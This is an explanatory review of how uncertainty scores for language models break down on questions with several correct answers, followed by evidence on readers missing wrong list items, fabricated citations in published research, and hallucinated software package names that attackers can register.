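Token probability, agreement and semantic entropy all depend on how widely a model's answers are spread. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, uses "uncertainty" for this spread and "confidence" for the model's belief that its answer is correct. Using one to estimate the other assumes that a model will repeat an answer it knows and guess differently each time when it doesn't know. This assumption can fail even when only one answer is right. In an example from the survey, a small model's sampled answers to a maths question agree with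 each other but are wrong.

### Six right answers and six guesses

Suppose a model has to name one animal unique to Australia, and it is equally likely to give any of six correct answers. It is always right, and the entropy of its answers is ln 6, or about 1.79. If a question has only one correct answer and the model is equally likely to give any of six guesses, it is wrong at least five times out of six, but the entropy is the same. Each answer has a probability of 1/6 in both cases, so token probability and agreement can't distinguish them either.

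Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that this problem is general. They compare the model's distribution of answers, p, with a true distribution, p*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p).

H(p*) is the entropy of p*, the true distribution over answers, and more knowledge can't reduce it. KL(p* ‖ p), the sum of p* ln(p*/p) over all answers, measures how far the model's distribution p is from p*. Tomov and colleagues use this divergence to measure what the model doesn't know.

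If only one answer is correct, H(p*) is zero and the second part is −ln p(correct answer), which must be large when entropy is high. For example, if a model divides its probability between two answers with an entropy of 0.5, neither answer can have more than about 80%, so the second part is at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22, whichever answer is correct. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the second part is small, because the model may give a wrong answer high probability. But if the model's average error is small, it can't be confidently wrong often.

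If several answers can be correct, neither result holds. For any distribution p over K answers, the true distribution p* might equal p, which leaves the model nothing to learn. Or the only correct answer might be the one with the lowest probability under p. That probability is at most 1/K, so KL(p* ‖ p) is at least ln K. Nothing computed from p alone can distinguish these two cases. In the example with six answers, the model's ignorance could be 0 or 1.79.

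Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. If six models each assign probability 1 to a different answer, their disagreement is as large as possible. But if all six answers are correct and equally common, the average of the models' probabilities matches the true distribution exactly.

Tomov and colleagues also tested existing scores on versions of two question sets for which they estimated the true distribution of answers from how often each answer appears in text with the question's facts. They report that performance fell to nearly random. But matching a distribution is a stricter requirement than being right. One of their questions asks for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, and the estimated distribution is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time is always right, but its KL is about 0.9. A model that gives each name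 half the time has a KL of only about 0.06. For factual lists, tests that count correct and incorrect answers are more relevant.

### Headache medicine and MACE

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* uses two questions about headaches to illustrate the problem. When asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so its confidence, measured by agreement between samples, is 0.9. When asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it answers "acetaminophen" 6 times, "ibuprofen" 12 times and incorrectly twice. Again 18 of 20 answers are correct, but the paper gives the confidence as 0.3.

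That figure is the confidence in acetaminophen, 6/20. The paper's formula counts samples that match the most common answer, so the confidence should be 12/20, or 0.6, which is still well below 0.9. Semantic entropy shows a similar difference. It is 0.33 for the Tylenol question and 0.90 for the other, if we use the shares of the samples as probabilities and assume the two wrong samples agree.

To measure the effect, the researchers built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions with exactly 1, 2, 4 or 6 correct answers. The questions cover awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. A typical question asks for a person who received a given award between two years, and widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the wording. For the scores that require sampling, the researchers drew 20 samples per question.

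The table shows results for LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, averaged over the six subjects. All figures are percentages, and the researchers converted semantic entropy H to a confidence of e⁻ᴴ.

| Measure | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 6 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
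| Token probability, adjusted for length | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Probability of "True" | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement is close to the model's accuracy when a question has one correct answer, but almost 26 points too low when it has six. The model's stated confidence is too high throughout and barely changes. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrows only because the questions get easier.

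Token probability is calculated from a single answer, but it still falls when a question has several correct answers. The researchers traced this to the first token. If two people won a prize, the model has to choose between two first names at that point. The average entropy of the first token rose from 1.22 for questions with one correct answer to 1.68 for questions with six.

Underconfidence would do little harm if correct answers still ranked above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing. On questions with one correct answer, agreement had an AUROC of 80.2% and semantic entropy had 78.9%. On a mixture of all four kinds of question, they fell to 75.3% and 72.5%. Both scores still rank answers much better than chance, so the paper's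 description of this as a collapse is too strong.

Agreement fell more in larger models. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, it dropped by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA but only 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more of the correct answers and alternates between them. As evidence, they count how many different answers each model gives with reasonable probability. For GPT-4o, agreement was lower on questions with more such answers, with a rank correlation between −0.68 and −0.82. But for the large LLaMA, the correlation weakened from −0.39 with one correct answer to −0.06 with six, where the explanation predicts the strongest effect. The cause of the size effect is therefore less certain than the effect itself.

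### The same facts with one right answer or several

MACE changes the range of years or amounts in a question, which also changes how easy it is to guess correctly. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares more closely matched questions. It starts with questions that have a known list of answers, such as the two main factions in the English Civil War, and rewrites each in three ways. One version adds a clue so only one answer is right, and another asks for any one of the answers. The third removes a key detail, so the model should ask what the user means. GPT-5 drafted the questions and people checked or corrected them, which left 539 sets of three.

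The study tested 16 scores on five models. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much a user gains by discarding the most uncertain answers. A program discards answers in order of uncertainty, up to 75% of them, and tracks the accuracy of the rest. With A for the area under the resulting curve,

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

An uncertainty score gets 1 if using it to discard answers removes every wrong answer before any correct one. It gets 0 if it does as well as discarding at random, and a negative value if it does worse.

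All 16 scores did worse, on average, when several answers were right. Agreement fell from 0.511 to 0.386 and token probability from 0.580 to 0.417. The table gives the results for semantic entropy and stated confidence by model.

| Model | Semantic entropy: one right → several | Stated confidence: one right → several |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 → 0.640 | 0.427 → 0.201 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.605 → 0.484 | 0.437 → 0.338 |
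| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.533 → 0.530 | 0.572 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.743 → 0.237 | 0.764 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 → 0.252 | 0.855 → 0.295 |
| Average | 0.589 → 0.429 | 0.611 → 0.262 |

The averages combine very different results. Semantic entropy lost two thirds of its value for the largest Llama model but none for the smallest. Four of the 16 scores improved slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, and seven did for Qwen. The researchers suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the right answers and so keep repeating it.

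The fall in stated confidence is harder to explain, because saying how sure you are of "Royalists" doesn't require choosing between the factions. Part of the fall may come from the labels. The two largest models were less accurate when several answers were right, although those questions should be easier. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 84.6%, and GPT-4.1's from 94.8% to 91.8%. Gaps in the reference lists could explain this. If a correct answer is missing from the list, it is marked wrong, and a model's well-founded confidence in it counts as a failure of the score.

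The results for the strongest models also depend on few errors. GPT-4.1 gave 28 wrong answers to the questions with one right answer and 44 to the others, so a few wrong labels could change its figures noticeably.

A smaller test covers two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and uses only scores that don't need token probabilities. When questions had several right answers instead of one, the result for stated confidence fell from 0.625 to 0.475 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.209 for GPT-5.6. Counting the different meanings among GPT-5.6's samples gave 0.340 with one right answer and −0.029 with several.

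Unclear questions instead led to uncertainty scores that were too low. The five models in the main test almost never asked for clarification, and usually picked one reading and answered with apparent confidence. A score may therefore be high because a question has many good answers, or low because the model has overlooked a second reading.

### When the model gives the whole list

Nearly all of this evidence comes from "name one" questions. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) is an exception because it asks models for every answer, such as all the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. It has 2,042 questions, including 642 on world knowledge, and uses precision as its main measure of a list's quality.

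Yang and colleagues measured agreement by sampling five lists for each question and averaging the overlap between every pair of lists. Token entropy is the spread of the model's probabilities at the first token of each answer. The table shows AUROC on world knowledge, averaged over five models for agreement and stated confidence and over six for token entropy.

| Score | Questions with one answer | Questions with several answers |
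|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80.95 | 78.82 |
| Token entropy | 74.87 | 68.17 |
| Stated confidence | 65.16 | 61.93 |

Agreement lost only about two points here because the questions asked for every right answer, while those on headache drugs and Civil War factions asked for just one. A model that knows all three judges can give a different name each time it has to name one, but it should give the same three names each time it has to name them all. A request for a complete list has one right response, so the premise holds again.

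*Why Don't You Know?* built its questions from MAQA's, so the two studies share much of their material. Their results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models and measures. But together the results suggest that the form of the request matters at least as much as the number of correct answers.

The average for agreement also hides big differences between models. The score fell from 81.56 to 62.11 for Qwen1.5-7B but rose from 75.83 to 85.02 for Mistral 7B. The questions with one answer were not rewritten versions of those with several, so the choice of questions may explain some of these changes.

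Most of the lists were short, and the main group of world knowledge questions averaged 4.5 answers. Yang and colleagues added 50 with more than ten answers each, but these also had complete answer sets, such as the members of the Commonwealth. By contrast, a model can't list every animal unique to Australia, so two correct lists may have little in common, and their disagreement would again look like ignorance.

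### Adding up confidence over several answers

The researchers behind MACE propose a remedy called Semantic Confidence Aggregation, or SCA. It adds up the probabilities of all the likely answers instead of relying on the most common one:

confidence = Σ p(s), over all sampled responses s.

The original version first groups the responses by meaning and drops groups below a threshold, but this made almost no difference. An answer that appears several times counts each time, so the total can exceed 1. It is therefore not a probability and is useful only for ranking.

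The sum favours a model that divides its probability between a few likely answers over one that scatters part of it across many unlikely ones. Suppose one model gives two answers with a probability of 50% each, and another gives one answer 50% of the time and ten others 5% of the time each. Agreement is about 0.5 for both, but with 20 samples, the first model's sum is 10, and the second's averages 20 × (0.5² + 10 × 0.05²), or 5.5.

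For LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, the sum had an AUROC of 76.7% on the full mixture of questions, compared with 75.3% for agreement, a small but statistically significant gain. On questions with one correct answer, the two were almost equal, at 80.5% and 80.2%. On 500 single-answer questions from another dataset, Natural Questions, the sum did worse than agreement, scoring 75.6% against 78.0%.

A large gain would be surprising, because the sum can't distinguish six right answers from six guesses. In both cases, each sample adds 1/6, so 20 samples total about 3.3. Counting each different answer only once would also give the same total for both, 1. Tomov and colleagues' proof applies to any such formula. The sum works to the extent that models' guesses tend to vary more than their correct answers.

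Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, found that six uncertainty scores predicted errors better on clear questions than on questions with several plausible answers. Their remedy was to train two small networks to predict errors, one for each kind of question, and use a label or a third network to choose between them. This improved the prediction rejection ratio of some scores by more than 10 points out of 100.

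It can be difficult to tell whether a question has one right answer or several. On AmbigQA, semantic entropy identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54, and the best signal from inside Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.73. List questions are easier to identify because the phrase "Tell me a list of" shows that there are several answers. But that doesn't show whether the six answers the model gave are correct.

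### Showing the model an earlier answer

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed another test in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). It uses more than the model's original distribution, so the proof that no formula based on that distribution alone can work doesn't rule it out. The idea is that seeing one possible answer should sway a model that is guessing but not one that knows the subject. The test has four steps.

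1. Ask the question and record how likely each answer is.
2. Put one of those answers in the prompt as a possible answer, and ask the same question again.
3. Repeat this with other answers to find p(a, b), the probability that the model gives a at first and b after seeing a.
4. Compare these probabilities with p(a) × p(b), the values they would have if the earlier answer made no difference.

The score is the mutual information between the two answers:

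Σ p(a, b) × ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))].

The two models each have six equally likely answers. If the animal in the prompt doesn't affect the answers of the model with six correct animals, every pair of answers has a probability of 1/36, which equals 1/6 × 1/6, so the score is zero. If the guessing model always repeats the answer in the prompt, only six pairs are possible, each with a probability of 1/6, and the score is ln 6, or 1.79. The test therefore separates the two models even though their semantic entropy is identical.

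The test depends on a knowledgeable model ignoring the answer in its prompt. The model may instead avoid repeating that answer, as models do when they write a list. If it always switches to one of the other five animals, the score is ln(36/30), or 0.18, which is still low. But if there are only two correct answers and the model always gives the other one, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. A model that is unsure between two guesses and always copies the one in the prompt gets the same score.

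Like self-evaluation, the test also misses firmly held mistakes, because the model keeps giving the same answer whatever the prompt contains.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues included this score among their six. If it measured only missing knowledge, it should be unrelated to whether a question is ambiguous. With Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, it identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.54, the same as semantic entropy. Both results are close to chance, so they give no sign that repeated prompting separates ambiguity from missing knowledge better than semantic entropy does in practice. The method also needs several rounds of prompting for each question.

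### Judging each item in a long list

A reader with a list of 52 answers needs to know which ones are wrong. Semantic entropy and the agreement between whole lists give one number per question, so they can show that a list is doubtful but can't identify the wrong answers. Token probability and agreement can also score each answer separately, but both have other problems on long lists.

An item's token probability depends on how many other items the model could have written in its place. Suppose a model knows all six members of a set and lists them in random order. The first has a probability of 1/6 and an uncertainty of 1.79, the second has a probability of 1/5 and an uncertainty of 1.61, and the last has an uncertainty of zero. All six are correct, but a fixed threshold would flag the early ones. Real models favour familiar items, which makes early items look more certain and partly offsets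 this effect. Yang and colleagues found that as the number of correct answers rose, the probability of the top answer fell, but the combined probability of the top five stayed about the same.

To measure agreement, a program could sample many lists from a model and count how often each item appears. If the model knows K correct items and lists n of them at random, each one appears in n/K of the lists. If it knows six items and lists all six, each appears in 100% of the lists. If it knows 100 Australian animals and lists 20, each appears in only 20%. If the model also wrongly included the echidna in 90% of its lists, a cut-off of 50% would remove every correct animal and keep the echidna. Asking for longer lists would make correct items appear more often, but it would also give the model more opportunities to invent animals.

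Comparing items only within the same list might avoid some of these problems, because those items all have roughly the same alternatives. A grader could then check the lowest-ranked items first, without a threshold that works for every question. None of these studies tests this method on lists as long as GPT-4's, so it is unknown how many of the errors the method would find.

A more promising approach is to turn each item into a question with one right answer, as Chain-of-Verification does, and apply the score to that question. For example, "Do echidnas live in the wild outside Australia?" has one right answer, "yes", no matter how many animals are unique to Australia. If a model's answers to this question vary, the variation probably reflects uncertainty about echidnas. The question has to test the condition that the item might fail, in this case living only in Australia.

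MACE provides some evidence on this approach, because the probability of "True" also comes from a separate question about one answer. That probability fell by less than four points as the number of correct answers rose from one to six, while agreement fell by more than fifteen. But for LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct, it ranked correct answers above wrong ones less reliably than agreement did, both on questions with one correct answer (AUROC 72.9%) and on the mixture (66.7%). For Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, it did better than agreement on the mixture, with an AUROC of 77.0% compared with 71.3%. The best score therefore depends on the model, and a developer would have to compare the scores on labelled items from similar lists.

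Asking about each item separately also takes many answers, since a list of 52 items with 20 samples each needs 1,040. Checking only the later items would take fewer, but it would miss early errors, such as those at the start of GPT-4's list of capitals.

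## Why readers miss wrong items, and what follows when they act on them

When the model's own checks miss a wrong item, the reader has to catch it. This is difficult because many of the other items are correct and the wrong ones are usually the same kind of thing. Johannesburg looks normal on a list of capitals because it is a large, famous city, whereas a bicycle would stand out.

### The cost of checking a list

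A reader who doesn't know the answers has to look up each item separately, because confirming that one animal is unique to Australia doesn't confirm that the next one is. At two minutes per item, it takes 104 minutes to check a list of 52, the average length in the GPT-4 study. Checking takes longer when a question has several conditions, because the reader has to check each item against all of them.

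Checking a few items is quicker, but it works best when many items are wrong. If 13 of the 52 items are wrong, five items chosen at random have a 78% chance of including at least one wrong item. If only three are wrong, the chance is 27%, so the reader will probably find no errors and trust the whole list. Starting at the top makes this more likely, because the first items tend to be the familiar ones.

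### How well people judge answers by reading them

Checking would take less time if readers could tell which items were doubtful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this skill on single answers, not lists, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice exam questions and others saw trivia questions, which they were told not to look up.

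In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table compares these participants' estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from token probabilities. The figures are AUROCs, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 74.6% | 60.2% |
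| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78.1% | 59.2% |

Suppose 13 of the 52 items on a list are wrong and the reader has time to look up 13. Choosing at random would find about three of the wrong ones. If the ratings of right and wrong items follow bell curves of equal width, a reader choosing by their own ratings, with an AUROC of 59%, would find about four, while a reader choosing by a score with an AUROC of 78% would find about seven. Results on real lists may be better or worse, because a reader can compare the items with one another but often has no explanation to judge them by.

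In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations shown to 179 other people. Participants trusted answers much less when the explanation included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am somewhat sure". They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and how sure the model was). Readers might likewise place unearned trust in a list with a confident sentence after every item, but the experiment didn't test that.

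The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the stated doubt matched the model's actual confidence. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful with a list than with a multiple-choice question, because the reader can delete an item without knowing what should replace it.

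Trained readers also have trouble spotting wrong answers. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025), three trained annotators independently judged 400 replies from real conversations in 2023. They agreed only moderately on which replies contained a hallucination, with a kappa of 0.591. These were ordinary chat replies, not specifically lists, and some of the disagreement may have been about definitions, since the study also counted replies that didn't address the user's request as hallucinations.

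### Invented references from chatbots

A request for the studies on a treatment is a useful list question for researchers who count errors, because a grader can check whether nearly every item exists. Databases such as PubMed, which covers medicine, record most publications.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, many of them small and none with web search, for references in four academic fields. Naser's program checked the resulting 69,557 references against three databases, and the share it couldn't confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably a little too high, because a model with web search found that 8 of 75 rejected references were real.

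Language models seem to invent more when the subject is obscure. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* examines six literature reviews that GPT-4o wrote about mental disorders. GPT-4o fabricated 35 of the 176 references (19.9%). The rate was about 6% for major depression, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are less widely known.

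Web search doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026), five graders each asked ChatGPT-5 for evidence on the same 70 treatment recommendations in orthopaedics. The model could search the web but didn't have to. It produced 350 lists with 2,736 references, and the graders classed 195 of them (7.13%) as fabricated. They counted studies missing from PubMed as fabricated, so a few of the 195 may exist.

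At least half of the lists had no fabricated reference, but only 8% had every detail of every reference right. ChatGPT-5 sometimes combined the titles of two similar studies, or listed a real study with the wrong PubMed number. A reader who finds a close match to a combined title may not notice that the reference is wrong, or may waste time working out which study it refers to.

Language models can also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten search-assisted systems gave as evidence. Between 3% and 13% of the links didn't work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Rao and colleagues count these as invented, although some could be real pages that the archive never saved.

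### Invented references in published papers

When people act on lists from language models, many invented references end up in published papers, even though each paper's authors, reviewers and editors have a chance to notice them.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in several databases and measured how much the share of unmatched titles had risen since before chatbots became common. From this increase, they estimate that papers from 2025 in four large collections contain 146,932 invented references. They put the rate in August 2025 at 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds social science manuscripts.

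A second audit, published in *The Lancet*, confirmed individual references as fabricated instead of estimating an excess. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part, reports that the researchers checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

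Both audits find that fabricated references are increasing, but they disagree on how many there are. In an interview by Lin (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, gives a rate of 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for early 2026. The audit checked about 39 references per paper, so this is roughly 0.014% of references. The 0.27% from Zhao, Wang and colleagues for the same archive is nearly 20 times higher. One reason is that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology points out, and didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed. The excess method would also count unmatched titles from any other cause that has grown since 2022. The true rate is probably between the two.

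Zhao, Wang and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested heavy use of language models. But dishonest authors and companies that sell papers can also invent references, so neither audit proves that a chatbot invented any particular one.

In most affected papers, the invented references are a small part of the list. The *Lancet* audit found an average of 1.4 invented references among the 39 or so it checked in each affected paper. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers in which less than a tenth of the references were unmatched. There are exceptions, such as a paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake. When an invented reference names real people, they tend to be productive, highly cited researchers, which makes the reference look familiar to a specialist.

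Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, passed its moderation. They also checked the journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, where 85.3% of the invented references remained. Moderators aren't expected to audit references, and few reviewers are likely to look up every one, so these figures don't show that reviewers looked at the invented references and believed them.

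People who check can still miss a wrong item. Topaz told Lin about using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking all the references, knowing that chatbots invent them. A journal editor still found one that didn't exist. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an editorial coauthored by the editors of a higher education journal, in which at least nine of the 31 references didn't exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

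Specialists in language models make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025.

Invented references can do harm long after the first reader accepts them. The University of Eastern Finland says some have already appeared in other articles and in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. At the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers.

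### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it often names the packages that the program needs, and some of those names match no package in the registry. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B was asked for Python packages that work with a weather centre's tools. The model named real packages, such as cffi and iris, along with ecmwfr and pyeawr, which aren't on PyPI.

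In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked the package names against the registries' lists. Of the 2.23 million packages named, 19.7% didn't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table also includes a test of eight models, several very small, from *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026).

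| Study | Models | Invented package names |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | three commercial GPT models | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | open models | 21.7% |
| Churilov | five models from four companies | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | eight models, Python only | 24.7% |

Churilov concludes that the best models invent package names about as often as commercial models did in 2024, and that leading open models have caught up, since DeepSeek V3.2 invented 4.8% of its names. The comparison over time is only approximate, because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models which packages a program needed, while Churilov took them from the code and installation commands.

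Only 2.2% to 3.4% of the newer models' replies contained an invented package name. For long lists, the per-question rate is usually much higher than the per-answer rate, but here it is lower because many replies don't name any packages. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged about three package names for every four replies.

### Why a recurring false name is dangerous

Anyone can publish a package under an unused name, usually without review. If a model regularly recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can learn the name by asking the model similar questions, and then publish harmful code under it. The next programmer who follows the model's advice installs that code. The attack fails if the model invents a name once and never uses it again.

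Many false package names recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to a false name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Most false names were unique to one of the 16 models, but Churilov found 104 that all five newer models produced, so a single package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products.

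One experiment showed that people or their software install packages that models recommend by mistake. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept recommending. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people who followed a model's advice is unknown.

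Attackers have registered few of these names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, somebody registered 25, or about 1%, within six months. At least one of those 25 packages contained malware, and some of the others may belong to researchers or to people protecting the name. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

### What a registry check catches

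A program can look up every name in a registry within seconds, which removes most of the work of checking. Rao and colleagues gave three search-assisted models a tool that tests web links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links it had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

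Agreement between models is a weaker test of whether an item is real. In Naser's audit, 95.6% of the references that at least three models gave were real. But in Churilov's study, all five models gave the same 104 nonexistent package names.

Registry checks also mark some correct answers as wrong, as happens with any incomplete list of correct answers. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct code as wrong because a package can have one name in the registry and another inside a program. Fixing this and similar mistakes lowered every model's measured error rate by about a fifth. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which audited references in computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious entries and confirmed only 30 as fabricated after checking by hand.

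False alarms are a much bigger problem for an audit than for one reader. If a program wrongly flagged one real reference in a thousand, it would have raised about 97,000 false alarms in the *Lancet* audit, compared with 4,046 fabrications. For a single list, even a crude check saves time. The first matching step used by Zhao, Wang and colleagues failed to find 4.9% of references, so a reader with a list of 52 real ones would have two or three left to look up by hand. At two minutes each, that would take about five minutes, instead of 104 for the whole list.

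The registry check becomes less safe once somebody registers an invented name. Spracklen and colleagues point out that a malicious package passes it as easily as a genuine one. At the rate Churilov measured, the check would still catch about 99% of invented names after six months, but any malicious packages would be among the 1% it missed. So a programmer also needs to look at who published a package, how long it has existed and what it does.

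A correct item in a list must fit the question as well as exist. Bernstein and colleagues didn't test whether the studies that ChatGPT-5 cited supported its recommendations, so they treat the 49.34% of references with fully correct details as an upper limit on how many a doctor could rely on. For the questions about animals, foods and capitals, checking that each item exists would catch an invented lizard but not the echidna, raspberries or Johannesburg, which are real but wrong answers to those questions.
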